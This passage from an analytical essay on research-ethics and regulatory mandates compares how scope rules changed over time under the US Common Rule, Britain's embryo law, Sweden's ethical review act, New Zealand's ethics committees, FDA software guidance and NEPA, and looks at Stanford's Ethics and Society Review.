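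The clause would still need to specify who decides whether a project falls within paragraph (l)(1). One solution would be to accept the researcher's signed description unless the university can show that it is false. This would put the burden of proof on the university, but it would also let through some community studies that researchers describe generously. Someone outside the university would also have to hear complaints, and the 2017 rule left out a 2011 proposal to require every institution to provide an appeal.

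Such a clause would probably have needed an act of Congress. Congress wrote the 1974 statute to require review boards, and using it to forbid a private university from supervising its own employees would go well beyond that purpose. The agencies can, however, amend the exclusion itself through the same rulemaking process that created it. Gill's *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026), a critical account of a plan to loosen the rules, reports that HHS has already put a new revision of the Common Rule on its agenda.

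## How have other narrow mandates and exclusion lists fared over time?

Only a vote can change the wording of a statutory list, but courts and agencies can change what it covers sooner by interpreting the same words differently. Both kinds of change have happened to Britain's 1990 law on embryo research. In the United States, Congress removed some medical software from regulation in 2016, and officials have since revised their interpretation of that exclusion without a new vote. Sweden's parliament widened the country's law on ethical review and is now scaling back the expansion. New Zealand's government narrowed the work of health ethics committees by rewriting their procedures.

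### What British researchers may use embryos for

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses British fertility clinics and research on human embryos. Anyone who wants to create, keep or use an embryo outside the body needs a license. Under the original Act, the HFEA could license research only if the work seemed "necessary or desirable" for one of five purposes: advancing infertility treatment, explaining congenital disease, explaining miscarriage, improving contraception, or detecting genetic abnormalities in embryos before implantation. The HFEA also had to be satisfied that the project needed embryos. Each license covered one project and lasted three years at most.

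Ministers could add purposes by regulation, but any addition had to serve research that would increase knowledge about disease or about how embryos form and develop, or help people apply such knowledge. Allowing cosmetics testing on embryos, for example, would have required a new Act.

In 2001 ministers, with Parliament's approval, used almost all of this discretion. *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001* added three purposes: increasing knowledge about the development of embryos, increasing knowledge about serious disease, and enabling people to apply that knowledge. The wording closely follows the limits in the Act but omits the creation of embryos and diseases that are not serious.

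Seven years later, Parliament replaced the whole list with eight "principal purposes" in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*. The Act also gives the HFEA more discretion than before by letting it license research that it thinks may produce knowledge useful against serious disease. Researchers may now apply to use human admixed embryos, which combine human and animal material. Ministers can still add purposes, and the new paragraph drops the old limits on what they may add.

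The 2008 Act also dropped the 1990 rule that a research license could not authorize altering the genetic structure of a cell in an embryo unless regulations allowed it. The HFEA later licensed the Francis Crick Institute in London to use the gene-editing technique CRISPR-Cas9 on human embryos, a decision that the HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023) describes as a world first.

None of these changes is mission creep, because lawmakers made them openly and each one let researchers do more. The list of purposes limits what the HFEA may permit, so a longer list relaxes a ban and does not bring new activities under review.

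A list of purposes does not control how a regulator inspects. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), Lord Winston, a fertility specialist, said that the HFEA's inspectors one year called his laboratory the best they had visited. The next year a different group condemned it, although the laboratory had changed nothing that the first group praised. A leading embryologist there then gave up embryo research. This is one aggrieved scientist's account, but the Act's limits on purposes would not have prevented such an episode.

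### What counts as an embryo

The 1990 Act defined an embryo as a "live human embryo where fertilisation is complete" (quoted in ICLR's *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*). Scientists then developed cell nuclear replacement, a cloning technique that replaces an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell and involves no fertilization. Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-life Alliance, argued in court that the result was therefore not an embryo under the Act. *Cell phoney*, a journal article on the case, points out that if he was right, people could have created and used cloned human embryos without any regulation.

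Quintavalle won in the High Court but lost in the Court of Appeal and, in 2003, in the House of Lords, according to the Select Committee on Science and Technology's *Fifth Report*. The judges reasoned that Parliament had meant to regulate live human embryos outside the body, however scientists made them. Parliament later removed the reference to fertilization, and the amended Act defines an embryo as "a live human embryo" and treats admixed embryos separately.

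The case is hard to classify. The regulator's scope grew beyond the statute's literal words without a vote, which looks like mission creep. But if the judges were right about what Parliament intended, the scope had not changed, and only the statute's wording was out of date.

A similar question has now arisen about stem cell-based embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells to mimic early embryos. These models fall outside the Act. Cambridge Reproduction and the Progress Educational Trust published a voluntary code for them in 2024. In a June 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, warned against bringing the models under the rules for embryos. It reported that a similar legal interpretation has effectively halted such research in Australia. The council wants Parliament to state that models and embryos are legally distinct, ban anyone from implanting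 a model for reproduction, and set up a "sandbox" in which the regulator could test lighter rules.

The HFEA's mandate has also left gaps on the clinical side. Apricity, which called itself a "virtual IVF clinic," closed suddenly in December 2024. It arranged treatment online and licensed clinics carried it out, so the company was outside the HFEA's remit, and patients were told to complain to trading standards officials. In *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for the June debate, the HFEA asks for a remit that covers online services, an explicit duty to protect patients, and the power to impose fines.

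The HFEA has thus asked Parliament for wider powers instead of simply starting to use them, as a body engaged in mission creep would. It also does not want every task on offer. Baroness Deech, a former HFEA chair, told the Lords that it seemed unwilling to take on surrogacy. According to the briefing, the way the HFEA regulates has not changed since 1990. Its narrow mandate has held, but this left Apricity's patients somewhat worse off.

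### The 14-day limit

British researchers may not keep an embryo for research beyond 14 days, or beyond the appearance of the primitive streak, an early sign of the body's axis, if that comes first. Parliament has not changed this limit since 1990. For most of that time it was easy to obey, because nobody could grow a human embryo in the laboratory that long. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, comments in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that the limit at first had "little if any effect" on scientists' freedom. Its survival through those years is little evidence of how well a statutory limit resists pressure.

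Pressure to extend the 14-day limit on human embryo research began once scientists could keep embryos alive that long. In 2024 the HFEA recommended that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, 2024). In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a maximum of 30 days. Under its proposal, researchers who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a specific limit for their project, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a condition of the license.

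Supporters of extending the 14-day limit on embryo research expect it to help scientists understand miscarriage and congenital conditions, many of which arise after day 14. Smajdor replies that the public hears about these benefits from the scientists who stand to gain, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. On this view, the limit may always have been a symbol of what the public would accept rather than a moral constraint. If so, it will probably move whenever it starts to restrict research. It has not moved yet, and in June 2026 a government minister told the Lords that there was no time to reform the Act in the current parliamentary session.

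Some changes now require Parliament to reopen the whole Act, which it rarely does. The HFEA suggests a quicker route, in which matters such as the 14-day limit could be changed by regulations that Parliament must approve. Parliament approved such regulations in 2015 for treatments that avoid inherited mitochondrial disease. Elected politicians would still make the decision, but a second extension would be as easy as the first.

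### Sweden's wide law and its partial retreat

Sweden put ethical review into law in 2003. The news item *Changes in the Ethical Review Act* (2005) describes an official report that recommended extending the law to research on sensitive personal data even when the people concerned had consented. Parliament later made that change. European law counts health, political opinions, religious beliefs and trade union membership as sensitive. A political scientist who records which party a group of named councillors support could therefore need approval, even if they have all agreed to take part.

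The law also has criminal penalties. Önep, the board that supervises compliance, had to refer even careless breaches to prosecutors. In Universitetsläraren's *Researcher wants to see changes to the Ethical Review Act* (2023), a researcher who had studied the law's effects said colleagues feared prosecution because they did not know which rules applied: "The risk of making unintentional mistakes is enormous." The study suggested letting Önep overlook minor breaches, or exempting research whose subjects had consented, which resembles the Finnish system.

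Much of the criticism came from the humanities and social sciences, according to Johansson, Bülow and colleagues' (2023) comparison of Sweden with other countries, *Undantag från kravet på etikprövning av humanistisk och samhällsvetenskaplig forskning*. In August 2023 the government asked Ulrik von Essen, a judge of the Supreme Administrative Court, to examine possible exemptions and the system of supervision. Some critics thought the assignment too narrow. In Universitetsläraren's *The narrow scope of the assignment could create new problems*, Jonas Åkerman warned that removing only the duty to prosecute could leave researchers worse off in one respect. Önep might criticize a researcher who could not appeal, while the university treated the criticism as binding.

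The bodies that run the system also saw problems with its scope. According to Universitetsläraren's *Damage limitation in anticipation of new ethics legislation*, both Önep and the authority that reviews applications wanted more room for urgent research during pandemics and wars and on patients in cardiac arrest. They worried that Sweden would have to rely on other countries' findings.

Von Essen reported in 2024. According to Times Higher Education's *Sweden's redrawn research ethics law 'a step in right direction'* (2024), academics responded with a cautious welcome but still wanted a broader overhaul. On March 19, 2026, the government sent its draft bill, *En mer ändamålsenlig reglering av etikprövning av forskning som avser människor* (2026), to the Council on Legislation, which checks the legal quality of bills. The draft would exempt some research on sensitive personal data and data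 about criminal offenses from needing approval. Parliament's education committee (Utbildningsutskottet) has since endorsed the changes.

Under the bill, the institution responsible for the research decides whether a project is exempt. The American exclusion of oral history left open who decides. But critics will blame the institution if something goes wrong. Because the bill lets researchers apply for review voluntarily, a university worried about blame could tell its staff to apply every time, much as many American universities still do with oral historians.

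Almost none of the growth in Sweden was mission creep, because parliament chose it. Even so, researchers' complaints were much the same as those about American boards. *Etikprövningens relation till den akademiska friheten*, a 2026 article in a Nordic law journal, accepts that review threatens academic freedom if it is too extensive or done for the wrong reasons, but describes their relationship as more complex than critics often assume.

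### New Zealand narrows review by procedure

New Zealand's health and disability ethics committees are ministerial committees under a 2000 statute, but standard operating procedures set out their role, according to guidelines from the country's Health Research Council (HRC, 2012). Whoever writes the procedures can therefore change what the committees review without parliament amending the law.

New Zealand's government reduced the scope of ethics review in 2012. A parliamentary inquiry the year before had looked for ways to attract more clinical trials, and the health minister promised faster committees focused on "protecting participants in higher-risk research," according to CenterWatch's *New Zealand to streamline ethics committee review system*. The government also cut the number of committees from seven to four and their size from twelve members to eight, according to the Nathaniel Centre's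 *Ethics Committees*.

Opponents objected before the procedures took effect. In an open letter on the news site Scoop, some complained that the draft would weaken safeguards for participants by narrowing review and sending some clinical trials through a faster process. The Nathaniel Centre, a Catholic bioethics center, feared that the changes threatened the committees' main objective, which had been to safeguard participants' rights and interests. In the Health Research Council's guidelines, the committees' new function is to "secure the benefits" of research by checking that it meets ethical standards.

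Evidence on the results is thin. The National Ethics Advisory Committee said in its *Annual Report 2012* that it had begun a project with the health ministry to monitor the changes. In the most direct assessment, *A Cultural Turn*, Smith and Tolich asked people familiar with the committees how those committees now handled duties to Māori under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. Some said Māori research ethics had "virtually dropped off the table." Others said consultation continued but had become trivial, and the pattern varied between committees.

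If these informants are right, a reform meant to focus on higher-risk studies also changed which concerns the committees took seriously. But the study relies on informants' impressions and does not establish whether participants suffered more harm or useful trials began sooner. The reform also shows that scope can change quickly when it depends on procedures. The new system came little more than a year after the inquiry's report, and a later government could widen review again by the same route.

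### Software that Congress took away from the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which the law defines broadly enough to include software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions. To qualify, a program must meet four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that it must not, for instance, analyze medical images. It must also support or provide recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, and let professionals review the basis for those recommendations so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

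The exclusion left the FDA to interpret the criteria, and in its 2022 guidance the agency read the third one, on recommendations, narrowly. A program that gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a set of options generally remained a device. This made some sense as a precaution, since a doctor may defer more readily to a single answer. But it produced odd results when only one option was medically reasonable, because a developer could escape regulation only by adding worse options.

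On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced this guidance. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency now intends to use "enforcement discretion" for programs that give one recommendation when only one is "clinically appropriate," a term the agency does not define. Under this policy, the FDA still regards the program as a device but chooses not to apply the rules. Developers get relief in practice but not the legal security of an exclusion, and a future commissioner could withdraw the policy.

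Two law firms' assessments of the revised guidance differ in scope but are compatible. Arnold & Porter calls the new reading of the third criterion a major change, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) considers the whole document and finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation, because many earlier policies remain. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA did not ask for public comment, which they consider unusual for a revision of this size.

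Only Congress could amend the software exclusion, but the FDA twice changed how it applied to developers without Congress taking part. The FDA's 2022 reading narrowed the exclusion, much as some universities narrowed the one for oral history, and its 2026 reading partly reversed that change.

### Lists of what is covered and lists of what is left out

If a law lists the activities that a body reviews, a new activity escapes review even if it is dangerous. Embryo models and online fertility clinics fell outside the British definitions because those definitions named older things. If a law instead covers everything except a list of exclusions, a new activity needs review even if it is harmless. Under the American rules for software, a new kind of harmless program remains a device until somebody can fit it into the exclusion.

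Britain's list of research purposes, by contrast, names the exceptions to a ban, so a new purpose is forbidden rather than exempt from review or subject to it. Such a list protects well against new dangers but also blocks new research that might be worth doing. To predict how any list will fare over time, one has to know how the law treats everything the list leaves out.

A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between listing what a body covers and listing what it excludes. Suppose ten new kinds of activity appear each year, one of them dangerous, and the legislature revises its list every 18 years, the time Parliament took to revise the 1990 Act. The number of new kinds not yet considered would grow to 180 just before each revision and average 90 over the period. On average, a list of what is covered would leave 9 dangerous kinds unreviewed, while a list of what is excluded would require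 reviewers to examine 81 harmless ones.

Let *D* be the yearly harm that review of one dangerous kind would prevent, minus the cost of that review, and let *C* be the yearly cost of reviewing one harmless kind. Listing what is covered is better when 9*D* < 81*C*, or when *D* is less than nine times *C*. If the legislature revised the list every nine years, both backlogs would halve and the threshold would still be nine. Frequent revision makes either list work better, but it doesn't help a drafter choose between them. The choice depends on how common dangerous new kinds are and how much harm they would do.

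The calculation assumes that legislators can tell dangerous activities from harmless ones when they revise the list, and that they wait for the scheduled date to do so. But a disaster might prompt an immediate revision. This makes a list of covered activities less risky where the first accident is small, but does not help where it might be enormous.

Some drafters combine a list with a general description. A US Senate bill, the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board to oversee federal funding for dangerous biology. According to The Lobby News' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), the bill covers work that could make certain high-risk pathogens, such as Ebola, spread more easily or cause worse disease. It also covers the study of any organism that could be "misapplied to pose a significant threat to the public." Herrin reports in *Senate Committee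 Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills* that a Senate committee approved the bill 11 to 2 in July 2025.

The general clause would catch a dangerous organism that nobody had thought to list. But many organisms could be misapplied, and the board would have to decide which threats are significant. Oversight bodies are usually blamed more for missing a threat than for reviewing too much, which would push the board to read the clause broadly. The list of pathogens sets a much firmer boundary, but it misses any dangerous organism that isn't on it.

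### Does it help if only the legislature can change the list?

The table sets out who changed each of these scope rules.

| Scope rule | Who changed it, and how | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| British list of research purposes | Ministers with Parliament's approval, 2001; Parliament by a new Act, 2008 | More research allowed |
| British definition of "embryo" | Courts, 2003, by interpretation; later Parliament | Cloned embryos confirmed as covered |
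| British 14-day limit | Nobody since 1990 | None |
| Swedish Ethical Review Act | Parliament, by amendment | Wider after 2005; narrower under the 2026 bill |
| New Zealand committees' remit | Government, 2012, by new procedures | Narrower |
| US exclusion for medical software | FDA, 2022 and 2026, by guidance | Read narrowly, then more loosely |

Scope changed fastest where officials could act alone. It changed in about a year in New Zealand and in less than four years at the FDA, while Parliament has revised the British Act only once in 36 years. This is some evidence that reserving changes to the legislature keeps a mandate stable.

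Only Sweden's parliament could amend its Act on the ethical review of research, yet it widened the Act within a few years, amended it again around 2020, and is now considering another reform. Requiring a vote slows change only if legislators are reluctant to hold one. British governments have had reason to be reluctant because a bill on embryos reopens old arguments. Deech, who favors reform, acknowledged the risk that legislators would "pile in with restrictions" unrelated to what the law needs. Ethical review of research seems to be less contentious in Sweden, which may make its Act easier to amend.

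The comparison also covers few cases, and the rules differ in more than who can change them. Embryo research moved slowly for many years, so the 14-day limit faced little pressure, whereas medical software changed a great deal within a decade. If the FDA's exclusion had concerned a slower-moving technology, its guidance might have lasted longer too.

The kind of wording seems to matter as much as who may amend it. Courts had to decide what "embryo" meant, and the FDA has interpreted a criterion about recommendations in two different ways, but nobody has found a way to reinterpret the 14-day limit. A number leaves a regulator very little room to expand its own scope, but it also stays fixed when the science changes. British researchers must still stop at day 14, although the regulator thinks the limit should be longer.

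## What happens when the law tells reviewers which harms to ignore?

Reviewers who want to weigh a harm can often get around a rule that tells them to ignore it, and some American review boards appear to have done so with the Common Rule's limit on which harms they may consider. In environmental law, the Supreme Court has ruled in at least three cases that federal agencies may leave certain indirect harms out of their reviews. Agencies have kept to those limits more easily, partly because they had already chosen to leave the harms out.

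### A sentence from 1978

Under the Common Rule, a review board can approve a study only if the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits (45 CFR 46.111(a)(2)). In judging this, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

The wording comes almost unchanged from the national commission that also wrote the Belmont Report. In a comment on its recommendations for review boards, printed in the Federal Register (1978), the commission said that boards weighing risks and benefits should count only what might result from "the conduct of the research", and not the later effects of its findings on policy.

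The commission added that those effects might bear on an institution's own decision about whether to allow the research, and that the board could advise the institution in such cases. The health department put the prohibition into its 1981 rules but left out this qualification. University officials may still refuse a study that a board has approved, but nothing in the provision prompts them to consider the study's social effects.

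The comment gives no reason for the limit, but later writers have offered several. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), a statement by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, describes long-range effects as speculative and highly contingent. *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* (2024) argues that state officials would raise serious First Amendment concerns if they suppressed research because they thought it misguided, and that work that looks dubious today may turn out to be right. The article also notes that boards feel unqualified to judge whether research benefits the public.

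According to the eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, boards weigh risks to subjects against "the importance of the knowledge" a study may produce. Much of that importance lies in what society could do with the knowledge, so the limit lets a board count the good uses of a finding but not the bad ones. This is hard to defend as a complete ethical judgment, but it makes sense as a restraint on boards. If they had to ignore the good uses too, they would struggle to approve any risky study that did not directly benefit its subjects.

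### What the limit protects

SACHRP gives the example of a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers with juvenile records. The study could stigmatize the family of any teenager with a record, and SACHRP thinks a board may ask the researchers to design and publish the study in ways that reduce that risk. The results might also lead a government to put such families under surveillance or send the boys to boot camps, but a board is not allowed to count that possibility against the study.

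The limit matters more when the reviewer has a stake in the outcome. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research*, a case study of research on toxic exposures, cites the provision in discussing a committee at the Massachusetts Department of Public Health. The committee protects the confidentiality of the state's cancer registry, but the department may also have a stake in studies that use the registry, because their results could oblige the department to act. The case study favors restricting the committee's role for that reason. It also cites a survey of 893 board members at 100 academic institutions, in which 36 percent had had at least one relationship with industry in the previous year. A board free to weigh remote effects could let such interests influence its decision and present them as policy concerns.

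Suppose, using invented numbers, that a study has a 1 in 10 chance of directly causing harm equivalent to 100 lost hours, an expected loss of 10 hours. The study might also lead to a bad policy that would make people lose 1 million hours, but only if four things happen in turn, each with a 1 in 10 chance. The expected loss from the policy is therefore 100 hours (1 million divided by 10,000). If the law tells the board to ignore remote harms, the board must weigh the direct harm but not the policy's, even though the expected loss from the policy is ten times as large.

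But nobody could estimate those four chances accurately. If the true figure at each step could be three times higher or lower, the expected loss might be anywhere from about 1 hour to 8,100 hours. With a range that wide, a board could reject almost any study and produce an estimate to justify it. The limit prevents this, but it also requires the board to ignore some real harm, which matters most when the remote harm would be enormous.

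### Do boards obey it?

There is little evidence on this question. For *How IRBs View and Make Decisions about Social Risks*, Klitzman (2013) contacted the leaders of 60 boards and interviewed leaders from 34, along with 12 other members and administrators. The boards differed in whether, how, and how much they weighed social risks. Some of this variation is lawful, because harm to a group can also harm the research subjects who belong to it. But the question of how far boards are responsible for broader health inequities also came up in the interviews, and the legal limit on which harms boards may consider might have been expected to settle it.

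Observation of board meetings suggests that members generally apply the approval criteria loosely. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarizes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. Panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88 percent of cases and often requested changes to the research design, but half the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. A panel that skips this comparison is not applying a rule about how to make it. This evidence is only indirect, however, because the figures do not show how often members brought up public policy.

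SACHRP reported in 2022 that boards regularly consider risks to people who are not research subjects, "despite the lack of a clear regulatory mandate". For example, the partner of a volunteer in a vaccine trial might catch the disease, or a volunteer's sister who never agreed to genetic testing might learn from the volunteer's result that a form of dementia may run in the family. SACHRP recommended that boards accept responsibility for such people, but only where the risk is more than minimal. It suggested that boards ask how probable, serious and foreseeable the harm is, and how directly it follows from the research ("causal proximity").

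SACHRP acknowledged the worry that this role is "extra-regulatory" and that critics would call it mission creep. It fits the definition, because the boards took on the work without a decision by Congress or the agencies that wrote the Common Rule. Many people would still welcome it, because the vaccine volunteer's partner has nobody else to rely on.

SACHRP treated the limit on long-range effects as a useful outer boundary and argued that boards could consider direct harms inside it, including stigma from published results. The commission's original wording would have made this harder, because stigma from a publication does not obviously result from "the conduct of the research". The regulation instead refers to risks that may result from "the research".

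### What federal agencies may leave out

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), passed in 1970, requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The Act does not forbid harmful projects, so opponents usually sue over what an agency failed to study. The two main Supreme Court rulings on the Act's causal limits therefore concern which effects agencies may leave out, and agencies may still study those effects. Under the Common Rule, by contrast, review boards should not weigh long-range effects.

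The first case followed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operator wanted to restart the undamaged reactor, and a residents' group argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first had to assess the psychological harm the restart would cause people living nearby. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

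The Court accepted that damage to mental health can count as an effect on health. But it required an effect to have a reasonably close causal connection to a change in the physical environment, much as tort law requires a "proximate cause" before holding anyone liable for an injury. The Court found the causal chain too long in this case because the residents' distress would come from their perception of a risk, and a risk of an accident is not itself a physical change.

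The justices were also worried about mission creep, although they did not use the term. If agencies had to assess distress about risk, they would need psychiatric expertise unrelated to their main work and would have less time for the physical environment. They would also have to distinguish genuine distress from opposition to nuclear power, which the Court thought extremely difficult.

In 2004 the Court added a test in *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen*, holding that an agency need not analyze effects it has no authority to prevent (Perkins Coie, *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*).

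The second main case concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, which the US Surface Transportation Board had approved. A federal appeals court threw out the approval in 2023. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the question on appeal was whether the board had to assess the extra oil drilling the line might encourage in the basin and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for the board in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) summarizes the holding as covering upstream and downstream effects of projects separate in time or space from the proposed action, or outside the agency's control.

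The vote was 8 to 0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, but Justice Sotomayor wrote separately for three of the eight, on the narrower ground that the board could not have rejected the railway over what other people would do with the oil.

Each case sets a different test of causation. For a harm to count, the 1983 test requires that it come through a physical change, the 2004 test that the agency could have prevented it, and the 2025 test that it not come from a separate project. Air pollution from a new oil well is physical, so it could pass the first test, but it fails the third because another company would drill the well at another place and time. The first test is probably the easiest to apply, since it is usually clear when a harm depends on somebody's fear. Lawyers can argue much longer about whether two projects are separate,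 and courts will now largely defer to the agency's answer.

After the 1983 ruling, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not have to assess psychological effects, and the reactor restarted in 1985. The 2025 ruling immediately reduced the legal risk of leaving effects out of a review. According to Perkins Coie, even when an agency has broken the Act and must do more analysis, a court need not always suspend the approval in the meantime. An agency that expects to lose in court for omitting an effect has good reason to include analysis nobody needs, and the ruling removes much of that reason. Its effect on the length or quality of reviews will be hard to isolate because, as Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA* points out, the Trump administration was already overhauling the review process when the Court ruled.

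### Harm to groups

The strongest complaints about the Common Rule's limit come from people who study genomics and large health datasets. Suppose researchers link a genetic trait to impulsive behavior and addiction in a small, identifiable community. The finding may harm everyone in the community, including those who never gave a sample. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Looking Beyond the IRB* that consent cannot solve this problem, because someone who refuses to take part is still exposed to the harm if other members of the group agree.

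Some of the groups do not exist until the research creates them. Waeiss and colleagues credit this point to Megan Doerr and Sara Meeder, who questioned in *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm* (2022) how well the Common Rule suits such work. An algorithm might sort people by sleeping and shopping habits into a category that predicts depression. Its members would not know they belonged to a group and would have no leaders for a researcher to consult.

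Waeiss and colleagues write that only the United States prohibits ethics committees from considering downstream consequences, in which they include group harms. SACHRP reads the same provision as allowing boards to consider harm to a group if it follows directly from the study or its publication. Boards can therefore find respectable support for either considering group harms or ignoring them, which may be one reason for the variation Klitzman found.

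Repealing the limit would protect these groups less than its critics might hope. SACHRP points out that research on data that cannot identify individuals is not human-subjects research, so the rules do not require a board to review it. In those cases, the group is unprotected because the Common Rule's definition of a human subject gives boards a narrow mandate. A reformer would have to widen both the mandate and the list of harms, and boards would then have far more to review.

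Opinion is divided on what to do. *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges*, an article on portable brain scanners, urges boards to extend their review to societal impact. An article by Carolyn Chapman and colleagues on whether the Common Rule needs revision to deal with group risks drew fifteen commentaries and an editorial. Chapman (2025) replied in *Wanted, but Elusive* that the main aim had been to start a discussion of what, if anything, should be done.

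### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

A group at Stanford University created a second review without changing the limit on what review boards may consider. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist in the group, explained that the boards are "explicitly excluded from considering long-range societal impact". Many AI projects don't need board approval but do need funding, so the group made its Ethics and Society Review a condition of receiving it.

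*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure in which grant applicants write a statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and commit to ways of reducing those risks. A faculty panel from several disciplines reads the statement and, if not satisfied, works with the applicants to improve it. Participating grant programs release no money until the applicants have completed the process.

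*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) reports that in its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals to a Stanford AI grant program and sent 16 of them (39 percent) back for further work. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the range of people researchers had involved in their plans, possible misuse of the results, and who was represented in the data. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to submit future projects, and 58 percent felt that the process had influenced their project's design. Among those whose proposals the panel had sent back, the figure was 67 percent, according to The Stanford Daily.

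These results are encouraging about the burden of review, since people who found the process pointless or humiliating would be unlikely to volunteer for more. They are much weaker evidence about harm. The sample was small, so the true share who felt an influence could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent. The people who designed the process also evaluated it, and the respondents might need the panel's clearance again. Nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had skipped the review.

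The review has continued. In *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues draw on five years of running it to argue that the National Science Foundation should build similar reflection into its own grants. The full submission by Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2024) explains how the process has changed since 2020 and what makes it difficult to administer.

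### A separate body or a wider one?

Waeiss and colleagues, some of whom helped create the Stanford process, argue against asking boards to predict social consequences. Boards are already overburdened, and their members are often poorly trained and lack the knowledge this work requires. A separate body can recruit people who have that knowledge. Using one also leaves the original limit on boards intact, so a board reviewing a drug trial has no excuse to delay it over its possible effects on health policy.

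But the same editorial warns that new regulatory bodies communicate badly with existing ones and apply rules unevenly. It responds that the Stanford panel coaches researchers instead of regulating them. A researcher who needs the grant cannot decline the coaching, so the distinction matters less than it seems.

The Stanford review also has a much broader scope than a review board. Its panel considers risks to society in general, which include nearly every harm that the 1978 commission did not want boards to consider. The founders announced this purpose openly, so setting up the panel was not mission creep, but the purpose leaves plenty of room for expansion. The Stanford Daily reports that the panel has already received ad hoc requests to review projects outside the formal grant process.

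The panel currently covers only the grant programs that take part, so it cannot stop a company or a researcher with other funds. Waeiss and colleagues acknowledge that expanding it to hundreds or thousands of proposals would take a lot of faculty time and could reduce the review to a checklist. They describe two other models. The European Research Council can write researchers' promises about complex ethical issues into the grant contract, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the social consequences of their papers.

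The number of separate bodies can also grow. *Ethical oversight in impact evaluations*, published in November 2025, proposes external advisory committees for the risks of social programs that researchers help to design. If every gap in a board's mandate leads to another committee, researchers could face as much review as they would under a single board with a wide mandate, with more paperwork.

A separate body seems the better choice when the excluded harms require different expertise, provided that it has its own written limits. The 1978 commission suggested a lighter arrangement, in which the board could warn the university about a study's social effects and the university would decide what to do. That would have kept remote harms out of the board's decision while still letting the university consider them.

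### Forbidding some harms or permitting only some

A law can list the harms reviewers must ignore or the only harms they may consider, and this choice affects how easily an outsider can check a decision. Suppose one board "shall not consider effects on public policy", while another "shall consider no harm other than bodily injury to participants". The table shows which objections each board could put in a decision letter.

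| Objection in the letter | Board that may not weigh policy effects | Board that may weigh only bodily injury |
|---|---|---|
| The drug might damage participants' livers | Allowed | Allowed |
| The findings might lead to cuts in welfare | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| The findings might shame participants' neighbors | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Someone might identify participants from their brain scans | Allowed | Not allowed |

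The second board's letter is easier to check, because a reader can compare each objection with a short list, and anything not on the list is an error. With the first board, a reader can catch only careless violations, because members worried about welfare cuts can leave that out of the letter and object to the sample size instead. That objection would not look suspicious, since the panels that Lidz and colleagues observed often asked for changes in research design.

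The law has to state explicitly that reviewers may consider only the harms it lists. SACHRP noted that no specific language prohibits boards from considering risks to other people, even though the Common Rule's approval criteria refer to risks to "subjects". The words "no harm other than" would have prohibited this.

A closed list can omit serious harms, as the table's last row shows. Identifying people from their brain scans could do them real damage, but the second board could do nothing about it until the legislature amended the list. Reviewers can also stretch the terms on a list. For example, a determined board might classify the faster pulse caused by embarrassment as a bodily injury. Numerical thresholds, such as those in some AI bills, leave less room for this.

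No one can check either kind of limit without written reasons. The 1978 commission wanted boards to explain to researchers why they had refused a study or required changes. The Common Rule requires a board to state its reasons to the researcher only when it disapproves a study, although boards more often ask for changes. The minutes must record the basis for those changes, but outsiders seldom see the minutes. A stricter clause might read: "The Board may require a change only if it names in writing the bodily injury to participants that the change would prevent." A researcher could then challenge any change for which the board had named no injury, without having to prove what the members were worried about.

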